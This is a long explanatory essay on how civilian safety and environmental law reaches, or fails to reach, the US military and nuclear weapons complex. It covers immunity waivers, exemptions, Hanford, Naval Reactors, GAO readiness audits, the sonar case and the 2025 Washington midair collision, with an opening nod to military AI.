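# Binding militaries to civilian safety rules, and what it would take for military AI

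## How civilian safety law reaches a military, or fails to

Armed forces do a lot of ordinary industrial work, such as overhauling engines, storing solvents and running hospitals. In the United States, a civilian department builds their nuclear warheads in what are essentially chemical and metalworking plants. A private firm doing the same work would answer to environmental, radiation and workplace safety regulators, but military bodies have often regulated themselves. For much of the twentieth century, the agencies that ran the most hazardous American sites also wrote their safety rules and decided whether anyone had broken them.

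That arrangement is self-regulation. Under external regulation, a body outside the agency's chain of command sets or enforces the rules and can order changes. The choice between the two has come up again with artificial intelligence, where the European Union's AI Act excludes military systems entirely. The long record, though, concerns older hazards such as toxic waste and plutonium. The United States has documented it most fully, so the law discussed here is mostly American.

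### Sovereign immunity and waivers

Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue or fine a government unless it has consented by law. Breen, who had advised the US Army on environmental compliance, traces the rule partly to the medieval belief that the king could do no wrong in *Federal Supremacy and Sovereign Immunity Waivers in Federal Environmental Law* (1985). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes justified it in 1907 by arguing that nobody can hold a legal right against the authority that makes the law on which the right depends. American law adds a second barrier, federal supremacy, under which state law cannot interfere with the federal government's work. Together, these rules mean that, by default, a state inspector who finds a leaking tank on an Army base can do nothing about it.

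Congress can consent to state regulation of federal sites by passing a statute, known as a waiver. Courts read waivers narrowly and accept state regulation only where Congress has made its permission "clear and unambiguous". That permission can arrive slowly, as it did with the Clean Air Act. The Act's 1955 forerunner had no provision on federal facilities. In 1959 Congress made a non-binding declaration that they should cooperate with air pollution agencies "to the extent practicable". In 1970 it required them to comply with federal and state air rules, but the Supreme Court held six years later that they still did not need state permits. Congress had to amend the Act in 1977 to add permits, record-keeping and submission to state authorities. One consequence of the delay, Breen's editors recall, was that the District of Columbia, which had to enforce the new Act, could do almost nothing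 about the federal power plant that lit Congress's own offices.

Congress can require an agency to comply with a law without providing the means to compel compliance, so a law can bind an agency on paper and change little. Breen compared the main pollution statutes in 1985, including the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA), the main US law on hazardous waste, and found that the mix of duties and means of enforcement differed from one statute to the next.

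| Statute, as Breen read it in 1985 | Must federal sites meet state standards? | Must they obtain state permits? | Can a state fine them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clean Water Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RCRA | Yes, for waste disposal | Yes | Only through a court, to enforce its own order |
| Noise Control Act | Yes | Very likely not | Probably not |

Some of these answers changed in 1992, when the Supreme Court took a narrower view of fines and Congress responded by opening federal sites to civil penalties under RCRA. Small differences of wording also matter. Courts have taken "requirements" to mean precise standards, such as a limit on the intensity of a sound, so the waiver doesn't cover a state's general nuisance law.

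A president can still order agencies to comply, as Jimmy Carter did for pollution standards in 1978. Breen treats that order as a superior's instructions to subordinates. It does not waive immunity, and courts have disagreed about whether an outsider can use such an order even to obtain an injunction, a judge's command to do or stop something.

### Four ways out

A military can escape a safety law in four ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

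- A *scope exclusion* leaves military or national security activity outside a law altogether. Carter's 1980 order on workplace safety in federal agencies, which the Office of the Federal Register publishes as *Executive Order 12196* (1980), applies to the whole executive branch "except military personnel and uniquely military equipment, systems, and operations".
- An *enforcement gap* exists where an agency must obey a law but nobody can penalise it for breaking it. Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, can send a federal agency a notice of violation but cannot fine it.
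- A *case-by-case exemption* releases a named activity from a law that otherwise applies, on the decision of a named official. Trump (2026), in *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations*, released flights over three states from most of the Clean Water Act for a year.
- *Access denial* means refusing an overseer the sites, people or records it needs. In the 1980s the Department of Energy (DOE), which makes and maintains US nuclear warheads, argued that admitting outside waste inspectors to its weapons sites would conflict with its authority under the Atomic Energy Act, as the environmental lawyer Dan Reicher recounted in Schroeder, McMillan and Reicher's *Regulation of Nuclear Materials* (1992).

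### Standards, permits, fines and citizen suits

Under American pollution law, Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) write national standards, and the states do most of the enforcing. EPA's *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) and Federal Facilities* describes how this works for hazardous waste. EPA authorises a state to run the programme and oversees its work. A site that treats, stores or disposes of hazardous waste needs a permit, which applies the general standards to that site by specifying which wastes it may hold, in which tanks or trenches, and what it must monitor. If inspectors find a violation, the regulator can order the operator to correct it, seek a fine or go to court.

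Federal sites pay state permit fees like anyone else, but not charges that amount to taxes, because states cannot tax the federal government. To distinguish a fee from a tax, the Justice Department considers whether the state charges public and private sites alike, whether the amount roughly matches the benefit to the payer, and whether the total collected stays within the state's costs.

Hanford, the site in Washington State that began making plutonium for nuclear weapons during the Second World War, shows how these rules apply to a weapons plant. Congress's auditors examined it in GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (1986). Washington gained authority to run the RCRA programme in January 1986. The next month the state and EPA issued an enforcement order over groundwater, because the rules required at least four monitoring wells around each hazardous waste disposal site and Hanford fell short at four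 sites. Hanford agreed to drill up to 77 wells by November 1987. Any permit system depends on the operator's own list of what it has, and the auditors found that Hanford's was incomplete. It had applied on time for permits for 13 waste units, but by September 1986 it had identified 12 more. A judge who finds a federal site in breach can order it to comply but let it keep running in the meantime.

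When regulators don't enforce a public law, private people can sue to enforce it through a citizen suit. Under RCRA, they can sue over a breach of a permit, standard or order, or over waste that may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. The Clean Water Act also allows citizen suits, and a recent one shows how an exemption can affect the whole system.

In 2023 a conservation group, the Oregon Natural Desert Association, sued the Air Force over training flights in eastern Oregon. The group alleged that chaff and flares, which aircraft release to confuse enemy missiles, were entering waterways without a permit. A federal judge found in August 2025 that it had standing and an adequate claim, according to Mealey's *Oregon Federal Judge Says Group Can Pursue Wildlands CWA Suit* (2025). President Trump then issued an exemption for the flights, running from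 20 April 2026 to 20 April 2027, that cited the lawsuit by name. It lifted federal, state and local water pollution requirements, and the sanctions for breaking them, except for two sections of the Clean Water Act on new sources and toxic pollutants. The White House justified the exemption on grounds of readiness in *President Donald J. Trump Issues Presidential Determination to Support U.S. Air Force* (2026), writing that "Excessive regulation threatens operational effectiveness." Craig Johnston, a law professor, said in OPB's *President Trump OKs supersonic jets over Owyhee desert* (2026) that the suit had become "almost impossible to win". The group dropped it, according to the Justice Department's *Challenge Dropped to Air Force's Fighter Jet Training Operations in Eastern Oregon*, so no court decided whether the Air Force had needed a permit.

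Presidents have had the power to exempt the military from environmental laws for decades. According to *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense* (Bearden, 2006), a briefing for Congress, the usual test is whether the exemption serves the "paramount interest of the United States", and most exemptions last a year and can be renewed. They were once rare, and by 1985 Breen could find only two under the main pollution statutes, both for housing Caribbean refugees at Fort Allen in Puerto Rico. In 2000 the president exempted the Air Force's site near Groom Lake, Nevada, from any waste law that would force it to disclose classified information to people without clearance.

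The Department of Defense (DoD) has found the procedure too slow for the number of exercises it runs. From 2002 it asked Congress for standing exemptions instead, which would in effect have turned case-by-case exemptions into scope exclusions. Congress granted them for migratory birds, marine mammals and part of the Endangered Species Act, but by July 2006 it had not done so for air pollution, hazardous waste or the cleanup of contaminated land. The waste proposal would have excluded munitions lying on an "operational range", and Bearden observed that DoD could put practically any of its land in that category, which would have let DoD widen the exclusion itself.

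### The Atomic Energy Act and the 1974 split

Nuclear weapons plants had separate safety arrangements from the start. The Army built the first ones in wartime, and a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the complex on 1 January 1947 (Hess, *Hanford*). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required private nuclear operators to hold a licence and meet published safety standards, but did not impose similar requirements on the government's own plants. Section 110 exempts facilities that contractors build or run for the Commission, and DoD's reactors, from the licence requirement (OpenJurist, *42 USC 2140*). The Commission made the weapons and was also the only body policing the radiation hazards of making them.

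Congress broke up the Commission in 1974. It put civilian reactors and other users of nuclear material, such as hospitals, under a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses, inspects and can penalise them. The weapons plants went to an energy research agency that became part of DOE in 1977, but they were not given a regulator. Reicher said on the 1992 panel that the new statutes "did not fill the regulatory vacuum".

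Environmental law has since filled part of this gap. The pollution statutes of the 1970s applied to federal sites in general, but RCRA excludes the main materials of nuclear weapons production: uranium, thorium, plutonium, enriched uranium, and the radioactive by-products of making them. In 1976 the Supreme Court read the Clean Water Act as excluding them too. DOE at first claimed that its weapons plants lay outside RCRA entirely. After losing that argument in a Tennessee court in 1984, it claimed that RCRA did not cover hazardous waste that also contained radioactive material. Almost everything at a weapons plant is somewhat radioactive, so Reicher thought the second claim cancelled most of the court victory. DOE gave way in May 1987. Under the settlement, EPA and the states gained authority over the chemicals in a drum of waste, while DOE kept authority over the radioactive material in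 the same drum.

GAO found that Hanford officials expected to generate about 1.4 billion gallons of radioactively contaminated liquid in 1986, and that the site discharged such liquid straight into the soil. The officials sought RCRA permits for some of these streams but treated similar ones as exempt by-product. State and EPA officials told GAO that they would not let a private company dispose of waste this way without liners and proper monitoring.

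### Workers and "uniquely military" equipment

Workplace law excluded the weapons plants in a different way. Section 4(b)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 makes the Act inapplicable to working conditions over which another federal agency exercises its own statutory authority. The exemption was meant to avoid duplicate rules, but at the weapons plants, where contractors' employees do most of the work, it left those employees' safety to the agency that had hired the contractors. OSHA (1974) recorded the Atomic Energy Commission's argument that the Act did not apply so long as the Commission set and enforced its own standards. OSHA did not contest the Commission's reading of its powers, saying that the Labor Department could not interpret another agency's statute, so the Commission decided how far its own exemption went.

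DOE and the Labor Department confirmed this division of authority in a 1992 memorandum. According to OSHA's *Department of Energy (DOE) and Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)*, contractors must currently follow most OSHA standards, but DOE inspects them and imposes the penalties. DOE's own staff in the same buildings come under Carter's 1980 order, and OSHA may inspect their working conditions. OSHA also covers contractors at DOE sites unrelated to atomic energy, including the government's oil reserves, as OSHA (2000) clarified.

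In the armed forces, civilian safety rules cover industrial work by civilian employees but not uniquely military work. The order excludes service members altogether. For civilian employees, OSHA's *Definitions* excludes the design of equipment such as warships, missiles and tanks, as well as field manoeuvres, flight operations and associated testing. Work with a private-sector counterpart is still covered, so a civilian mechanic who overhauls a fighter has OSHA's protection until the equipment trials begin. The services themselves define the process for designating something uniquely military. The Naval Safety Command's *Military Unique Designation* requires a written explanation of why the OSHA standard is infeasible, how the Navy will manage the risk instead, and how it will inform the people exposed.

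Even where the rules apply, OSHA has little power to make a federal agency comply. If an agency refuses entry, OSHA's field manual rules out warrants and subpoenas, and officials must take the matter up level by level through both bureaucracies. An agency that leaves a hazard uncorrected may receive a letter stating what a private employer would have been fined. If the Secretary of Labor and the head of the other agency still disagree, the dispute goes to the President, who oversees both.

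### Three views of the remedy

Defenders of self-regulation argue that the agency carrying out a mission has the expertise and the security clearances, and that outsiders will distort its priorities. Mark Schroeder, then DOE's deputy general counsel, warned on the 1992 panel that fifty state regulators with the power to fine could decide which sites the department cleaned first. If this view is right, agencies should mostly have found and corrected their own hazards.

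Reicher wanted ordinary regulators to oversee agencies with the same orders, lawsuits and penalties they use against private companies. On this view, secrecy and urgency are reasons for more outside scrutiny, and agencies will probably behave differently once they need permits and can be fined.

Others would give the job to a specialist overseer that understands the hazard, has security clearances and sits outside the chain of command. Congress created such a body in 1988, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, to advise the Department of Energy on nuclear safety. Such a board can inspect and report but cannot compel action, so it is unclear how much it can achieve.

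## The case for letting militaries regulate their own safety

The argument for self-regulation starts from responsibility. A commander or weapons-plant manager has to get a job done and keep people safe, and the two sometimes conflict. If one chain of command is responsible for both, someone in it has to make the trade-off and answer for the result. Outside inspectors are responsible only for safety, so they can order a plant to stop without being blamed if the warheads arrive late.

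Late in the Reagan administration, the Justice Department made a constitutional argument for this idea, the theory of the "unitary executive". It argued that because the president heads the whole executive branch, the president or a delegate must settle disputes between agencies, so EPA could not sue DOE or issue orders to it on its own authority. On the panel that Schroeder and colleagues published in 1992, Dan Reicher replied that by April 1987 EPA had issued 151 such orders to thirteen agencies without any objection from the Justice Department. The theory also doesn't justify excluding state regulators, who don't work for the president.

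Mark Schroeder, the DOE lawyer on the same panel, argued on practical grounds against letting states regulate the weapons sites. Colorado was then debating water standards for radioactive material that he said were stricter than natural background levels. He thought they were aimed at the Rocky Flats weapons plant outside Denver, and said DOE could not meet them. Cleaning up the sites would take about thirty years, he said, and the country lacked the laboratories and contractors to do it all at once. Fines could not speed up the work without that capacity, so they would "serve merely as a grant program to the states".

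If Schroeder was right about capacity, that is a good argument against fining an agency for missing an impossible deadline, but a weaker one for having left the agency alone. He told the same audience that DOE was in "gross non-compliance" after eight to ten years of "environmental neglect in favor of production priorities". A single chain of command had weighed the mission against safety and chosen production.

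Defenders also appeal to secrecy and expertise. An inspector who traces the waste at a weapons plant may learn how the weapon is made, and each additional person who knows could leak it. DOE used this argument, among others, when it tried to keep its weapons plants exempt from hazardous waste law. On expertise, defenders point out that the people who best understand a plant's processes mostly work for the agency or its contractors.

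### The 1984 Justice Department opinion

EPA disputed DOE's claim that RCRA did not apply to it, and in February 1984 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave its opinion in *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act*. The opinion concerned chemical waste from metalworking, electroplating, machining and similar work. RCRA already excluded the main radioactive materials.

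The dispute was over one clause in RCRA, the waste law. Under that clause, RCRA applies to activities under the Atomic Energy Act only to the extent that applying it is "not inconsistent with the requirements" of that Act.

DOE compared the two laws as whole systems and found three conflicts:

- RCRA gave states a part in issuing permits to federal sites, and the Atomic Energy Act gave them none.
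- RCRA let EPA and the states set waste standards, while the Atomic Energy Act let DOE set its own.
- RCRA opened sites and records to officials and often to the public, while the Atomic Energy Act restricted information about weapons.

DOE argued that these conflicts together exempted its plants from RCRA entirely. EPA wanted to compare the laws rule by rule, and accepted that some waste rules would not apply.

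The government's lawyers sided with EPA. DOE had claimed that Congress wrote the clause with private reactors in mind, but the text doesn't distinguish between private and government activity. Congress had also given the president power to exempt federal sites from RCRA, and the lawyers considered that the proper way to get a blanket exemption. DOE also already accepted that the Clean Water Act applied at the same plants, and had resolved most of the difficulties by negotiating with EPA.

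DOE also argued that its own safety orders were "requirements" of the Atomic Energy Act and so overrode RCRA wherever the two differed, which would have given it much more freedom. Under an order from December 1982, the plants had to follow EPA's waste rules "to the extent practicable". They didn't have to comply fully where the cost was unrealistically high for the risk, provided they used a cheaper method that was comparably safe. That may be a sensible policy, but the lawyers rejected DOE's argument, pointing out that it would let DOE escape RCRA just by writing rules that differed somewhat from EPA's.

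The lawyers still conceded that the secrecy rules in the Atomic Energy Act would prevail over RCRA's rules on access and disclosure. A waste rule would also give way if it stopped DOE from doing work the Act authorised, or if it conflicted with operating needs unique to making nuclear material or components. A state could not close a plant over a rule that conflicted with the Act, and the lawyers had "serious reservations" about whether it could close one over any other waste rule. If DOE still had a problem, it could ask the president for an exemption.

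The lawyers conceded less on secrecy than DOE wanted. They said a possible conflict with secrecy did not entitle DOE to turn away all inspectors, because much of the information about waste was probably not secret and officials could obtain security clearances. They allowed that some material might be too sensitive for anyone outside DOE, or outside DOE and EPA, and told DOE to work out with EPA which material that was. States could still write deadlines into a permit and ask a court to enforce them by means short of closure.

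A federal court in Tennessee also ruled against DOE later that year. The earlier opinion is more useful for judging the case for self-regulation, because the people who wrote it worked for the government and took DOE's concerns seriously. They agreed that the secrets were real and that some of the work was unlike anything in private industry. They concluded that these facts justified particular exceptions, and that DOE had to make the case for each one.

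### Naval Reactors

The best example of successful self-regulation is Naval Reactors, the programme responsible for the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. President Reagan set out its structure in Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982, to preserve practices it had already developed. In 1984 Congress required the order's terms to stay in force until changed by law. Congress preserved them again when it created the National Nuclear Security Administration, the semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy that runs the nuclear weapons programme.

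Naval Reactors has one office in DOE and one in the Navy, and the same person directs both. The order requires the director to have technical training and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and allows either a civilian or a naval officer to hold the job. The president approves the appointment, which lasts eight years unless the secretaries of energy and the Navy agree to shorten or extend it. Within the Navy, the director reports straight to the Chief of Naval Operations, its senior officer, and has direct access to both secretaries.

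The job covers a naval reactor's whole life, from research and design through crew training to disposal. It includes "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations" on reactor safety and radiation to protect the public as well as workers and crews. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* calls this "total responsibility". The Navy's reactors need no licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

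This design addresses some of the worries about self-regulation. A director who serves for eight years has to deal with the consequences of early shortcuts, and the officers who want a ship at sea do not write its reactor rules. But the director also designs and buys the reactors. Congress separated promotion from regulation for civilian nuclear power in 1974, while the Navy still combines them.

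The Navy's reactor programme says no American naval reactor has had an accident, or released radioactivity with a significant effect on the environment, since the submarine Nautilus first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines with all hands, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, and says its surveys of the wrecks have found no significant contamination from either reactor. Most of this evidence comes from the Navy, which takes the measurements and keeps much about the reactors secret.

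Outsiders have vouched for parts of the programme. Congress's auditors, who had criticised the rest of DOE for years, testified in 1991 that they had found no significant deficiencies in environmental, health and safety practices at the programme's laboratories and reactor sites. The Navy has also sent new reactor designs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for review, though not for a licence.

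The record is impressive, but it's hard to credit to the absence of outside regulation. The weapons plants operated under the same Act, with the same freedom from licensing and much the same secrecy, and they ended up in the condition Schroeder described. Naval Reactors had a narrow technical task and a long-serving expert in charge with the power to enforce the rules, and an agency doesn't gain either of those just by being exempt from outside regulation.

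### What DoD asked for, and what auditors found

Defenders of self-regulation also claim that civilian rules leave forces less ready to fight. DoD began seeking standing exemptions on this basis in 2002, when it sent Congress eight proposals, six of them to loosen environmental laws. GAO's *Military Training* (2008) reports the outcome of those six.

| Law | What DoD wanted | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
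| Migratory Bird Treaty Act | Permission to kill birds incidentally in training, after a court held that this broke the law | Agreed, in the fiscal 2003 defence act |
| Endangered Species Act | No "critical habitat" designations that might restrict training on its land | Agreed, in the fiscal 2004 act, where an approved conservation plan benefits the species |
| Marine Mammal Protection Act | Freedom from limits on Navy sonar | Let the Secretary of Defense grant exemptions of up to two years, and raised the threshold for "harassment" of animals |
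| Clean Air Act | Up to three years to bring emissions from readiness activities into line with state plans | Did not agree |
| RCRA | Munitions on operational ranges not to count as waste | Did not agree |
| CERCLA, the law on cleaning up contaminated land | The same munitions not to count as a release of hazardous substances | Did not agree |

Under a 1997 EPA rule, munitions fired on a range became waste only when somebody removed them from where they had landed. DoD wanted the two munitions proposals because it feared that if a lawsuit overturned that rule, a court might close an active range until DoD had cleared it. DoD could have sought a case-by-case exemption in that event. GAO found that DoD had seldom asked for one, though it had never been refused.

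GAO had been looking for effects on readiness since 2002, when it found that DoD's readiness reports showed high readiness overall but did not show how far environmental rules restricted training. GAO's *Military Training* (2002) reported that the services could not fully assess how their training ranges affected readiness, partly because they had not fully defined what they needed from the ranges. Its 2005 review described different problems, including impassable tank trails and faulty communications equipment. DoD had let its own ranges deteriorate, and GAO thought their condition was endangering troops as well as hampering training.

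For the 2008 report, the auditors visited 17 training sites, chosen with the help of earlier work on restricted ranges, and found many disruptions to training. At the Barry M. Goldwater Range in Arizona, the Air Force canceled 72 of 878 F-16 exercises in 2004 because endangered Sonoran pronghorn were present. Marines at Camp Pendleton in California could use only about 6 percent of its 17 miles of beach for major amphibious landings, because of protected species and competing uses of the land. At Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, new bald eagle nests had stopped naval special warfare training eight times in about three years.

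The auditors then read the readiness reports for fiscal 2006 and 2007, in which commanders rate their units and can explain any shortfall. When Army, Navy and Marine combat units had not trained enough, their commanders cited reasons such as a lack of people or equipment, but not environmental restrictions. Air Force officials said the same was generally true of their units, though GAO did not check their data.

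That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reporting system did not require commanders to mention environmental restrictions. Many didn't report the restrictions because they had found ways to work around them. At Camp Pendleton, marines planted flags to represent foxholes instead of digging into the beach. This met the training requirement, but the marines didn't practise digging in. Some officials worried that enough of these substitutions could leave troops vulnerable in combat. Others told units to treat a protected area as a minefield or holy ground, reasoning that real operations also have places troops must avoid.

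However, DoD ran the reporting system, and GAO had told it in 2002 to record such problems more accurately. The Congressional Research Service (2007) found that DoD could still cite only anecdotes and had no comprehensive way to track these problems. When the Army built a tool to measure restrictions, officials at its own bases objected that the data overstated how severe the restrictions were. GAO compared the tool's figures with the land actually available at Fort Lewis and Fort Stewart and found discrepancies.

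GAO concluded that DoD had not made "a sound business case" for exemption from the three laws that Congress had left unchanged, which cover air, waste and cleanup. DoD had given no specific example of these laws hampering training. It agreed to prepare a business case for future exemption requests, but did not accept that it had failed to explain the risks.

Other findings in the same report are more favorable to self-regulation. GAO found no instance in which the exemptions for birds and endangered species had harmed wildlife, and federal wildlife officials praised DoD's conservation work. Numbers of red-cockaded woodpeckers had risen at Fort Stewart and Eglin Air Force Base. But DoD still had to consult the wildlife agencies about actions that might threaten a listed species, and the Interior Department could suspend permission to kill birds. Since DoD was still regulated, only more lightly,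 its record is little evidence of what would happen without outside regulation.

### Sonar and the Supreme Court

Courts have accepted the military's account of its needs more readily than auditors have. The leading case, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), concerned mid-frequency active sonar, which finds quiet diesel-electric submarines by sending out loud pulses and detecting the echoes. Environmental groups blame the sonar for whale strandings. DoD accepts that it can affect some species under certain conditions, but told GAO that it was not known whether the sonar causes strandings.

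The Navy had twice used its new exemption from the Marine Mammal Protection Act to keep training with this sonar, but it was still subject to the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study significant environmental effects before they act. The Council, an environmental group, sued under that law over 14 large exercises off southern California. The Navy had written only a short assessment, in which it predicted no significant impact and concluded that it didn't need a full environmental impact statement.

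A district judge thought the Council would probably win, and in January 2008 let the exercises continue under several conditions. The Navy challenged two of them. One required it to shut off the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, instead of the 200 yards the Navy already used. The larger zone covered 121 times the area, so the Navy expected many more interruptions. The other required it to reduce the sonar's power in "surface ducting" conditions, when layers of water at different temperatures make sound carry further near the surface. President George W. Bush exempted the exercises from a coastal protection law, and the White House's environmental council approved substitute arrangements for the missing study, but the appeals court kept the conditions.

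The Supreme Court removed both conditions. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, held that the plaintiffs had to show that irreparable harm was likely. The lower courts had required only a possibility. He wrote that even if harm was likely, the public interest in realistic training outweighed it, and he gave "great deference" to senior officers who had sworn that the conditions would undermine the exercises. He added that military interests "do not always trump other considerations". The Court did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law.

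Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice David Souter, dissented. She argued that an impact statement is supposed to inform a decision, but the Navy planned to finish this one only when the exercises were almost over. She pointed out that the Navy's own short assessment predicted some 170,000 disturbances of marine mammals' behaviour and 564 physical injuries. If the Navy needed relief from the statute, she said, it should have asked Congress, because the White House council had no power to waive it. Justice Stephen Breyer took a position in between, and would have let the Navy train under the looser conditions that the appeals court had set while the case went on.

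*Winter* makes it harder for opponents to stop an exercise while a lawsuit is pending. But it adds little evidence that civilian rules damage readiness, because the majority relied on officers' predictions. GAO examined readiness data that same year and could not confirm the damage.

### Position broadcasting and the 2025 Washington collision

The environmental exemptions mostly put wildlife at risk, but an exemption in aviation affects everyone who shares the sky with military aircraft. In most controlled American airspace, aircraft must carry an ADS-B Out transmitter, which broadcasts their position, altitude and speed every second. A companion receiver, ADS-B In, shows pilots the traffic around them, but the law does not require it.

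The broadcasts are largely unencrypted, so anyone with a flight-tracking app can follow them. For that reason, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed with the Pentagon in 2018 that certain military aircraft need not transmit, and Congress wrote the exemption into the fiscal 2019 defence act, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). The security interest is real, since an enemy could learn a good deal from the movements of some aircraft.

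On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines jet approaching Reagan National Airport, next to Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was on a training flight for a pilot's annual evaluation with night-vision goggles. Its crew had permission to fly without broadcasting their position, and ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that the transmitter would not have worked even if they had tried to use it. The exemption may make such faults harder to catch, because crews who don't have to broadcast have little reason to check their transmitters.

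The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates civil aviation accidents, put much of the blame on the FAA, the civilian regulator. The NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport and did not act in time.

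The controller was also overloaded. One person was handling both helicopters and airliners, with 12 aircraft on frequency about 90 seconds before the collision, the board's chairwoman told Congress (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). About 20 seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a radio transmission from the helicopter blocked the key words. The helicopter crew twice reported having the jet in sight and took responsibility for avoiding it.

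The Army's safety system had failed too. The Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports and took little part in shared safety reporting, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), so its safety staff did not notice that helicopters routinely flew above the permitted altitude on these routes. The board also found that a collision-avoidance system using ADS-B In could have given the airliner's crew their first alert 59 seconds before the collision. It made 50 recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army.

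These findings reflect poorly on both outside regulation and military self-regulation. The FAA, an outside regulator with ample authority over the route, missed years of warnings. The Army had been trusted to manage its own risk in civilian airspace but was not collecting the information it needed to do so. A security exemption had also come to cover a routine evaluation flight.

The Army's own investigators came to support more broadcasting. Their report, finished in May 2026 and published in October after the victims' families had circulated it, recommended ADS-B Out around Washington and in the airspace of the busiest airports, and receivers for flights over dense cities. By then the Army had ordered checks of the transmitter settings on all 3,585 of its helicopters.

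Congress took longer to agree. The Senate passed a bill that would repeal the 2019 provision and let the FAA exempt only "sensitive government missions". In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 for it, one vote short of the two-thirds the procedure required. The House then passed its own version, with wider exceptions for the military. Funk (2026) reported in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that by mid-November negotiators had settled the terms for civilian aircraft but were still arguing over the military ones.

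Congressional leaders announced a deal on 7 December. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), training and other routine flights would no longer qualify for the exception to the broadcasting requirement, and neither would flights carrying most federal officials. The FAA would review the exceptions every year, the Transportation Department's inspector general would audit the FAA's oversight, and GAO would compare how often agencies used the exception before and after the change. Military aircraft in crowded airspace would also have to carry receivers, except on special high-security missions. Congress had not yet voted on the deal at that point, so the 2019 exemption remained law.

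## The case for outside control, by ordinary regulators or a specialist body

Critics of self-regulation disagree about whether ordinary regulators or a specialist body should police hazardous military work. By the mid-1990s, the two sides were testifying against each other in Congress.

### The same rules as a private firm

In 1990 a task force from the offices of state attorneys general and governors published recommendations on pollution at federal sites. The first was that Congress should clearly waive the federal government's immunity from federal and state environmental laws. In 1999 Victoria Peters, a lawyer in the Colorado attorney general's office, was still arguing for such a waiver in CERCLA, the cleanup law.

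Peters (1999), in *Yes, We Do Need a Clarification of the CERCLA Sovereign Immunity Waiver*, focused mainly on who interprets the rules. DoD accepted that its cleanups had to meet state standards, but it read the law as letting the agency that had caused the pollution decide which standards applied to a site, what they meant there and when to waive them, a freedom no private polluter has. She quoted a memo in which Air Force lawyers considered whether bases should get state permits for the sake of good relations with regulators. They advised against it because the regulators would then "in essence determine substantive requirements" of the cleanup.

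She also had some evidence of what happens when an agency checks its own work. The Army Corps of Engineers decides which former military sites need no further action. State waste officials surveyed one another about those decisions in 1998, and more than half of the 39 states that replied had reason to think some were unsound. Six states had re-examined 66 of the sites and found that 32 needed more work. They may have picked sites they already doubted, so the error rate elsewhere could be lower.

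The Federal Facility Compliance Act, which began as legislation in 1991–92, opened federal sites to fines under RCRA. Its sponsors presented it as a repair to existing law. George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader, said it would restore powers that Congress believed it had granted the states in 1976. Senator Howard Metzenbaum said much the same, and Representative Dennis Eckart complained that Congress should not have needed to act. Metzenbaum and Eckart were both from Ohio, which was then in court with DOE over the department's uranium plant at Fernald. Equal treatment was popular. Mitchell's bill had 53 co-sponsors and passed the Senate by 94 votes to 3, although its supporters had first weakened it to avoid a filibuster, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Hazardous Waste and Federal Facilities* (1991).

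The legal scholar Robert Percival explained in *Overcoming Interpretive Formalism* (1993) why fines mattered so much to the states. Without them, a state that found a violation by a federal agency had to win an injunction or negotiate an agreement, and could seek a penalty only if the agency then broke the injunction or agreement. An agency therefore lost nothing by waiting to comply until someone caught it. By contrast, EPA sets fines for private firms high enough to recover whatever they saved by delaying.

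Percival also thought that agreements without penalties were unreliable. DOE signed a cleanup schedule for Hanford in May 1989, and in January 1991 it announced a delay of one to two years in building the plant that would treat the most dangerous waste. But DOE delayed because it was unsure whether it could move the waste safely, and a fine would not have resolved that doubt.

### A board built for the hazard

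The argument for a specialist body came from the reactors that made material for warheads. State inspectors can count monitoring wells, but few could judge whether a reactor would stay cool in a serious accident. In the autumn of 1986, the contractor at DOE's Savannah River Plant in South Carolina cut the reactors' power because the cooling might not be adequate in such an accident. Experts from the National Academy of Sciences, which was reviewing the reactors at DOE's request, thought the cut was too small, so DOE reduced the power again. Dexter Peach of GAO described the episode to senators in his testimony, *Key Elements of Effective Independent Oversight of DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1987).

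The National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, wrote the review, *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* (1987). It credited the contractors with excellent records, no major reactor accidents, and a record on lost workdays at least ten times better than that of American industry as a whole. Those findings are consistent with the worry about cooling, because a plant can go for years with few injuries and still have too little margin for a rare accident, a problem that takes a reactor engineer to notice.

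Peach wanted any overseer to be independent of DOE, technically expert, able to inspect as needed, and open with the public about its findings, with clear authority to make DOE respond. DOE had already asked a panel of outside experts to review its N-reactor at Hanford. DOE's internal studies had already identified almost all of the panel's recommendations. DOE shut the reactor for safety upgrades some months later, but it had no obligation to adopt the recommendations or explain why it hadn't. Peach warned that a board without influence over DOE could easily become another "consultant-type" organisation.

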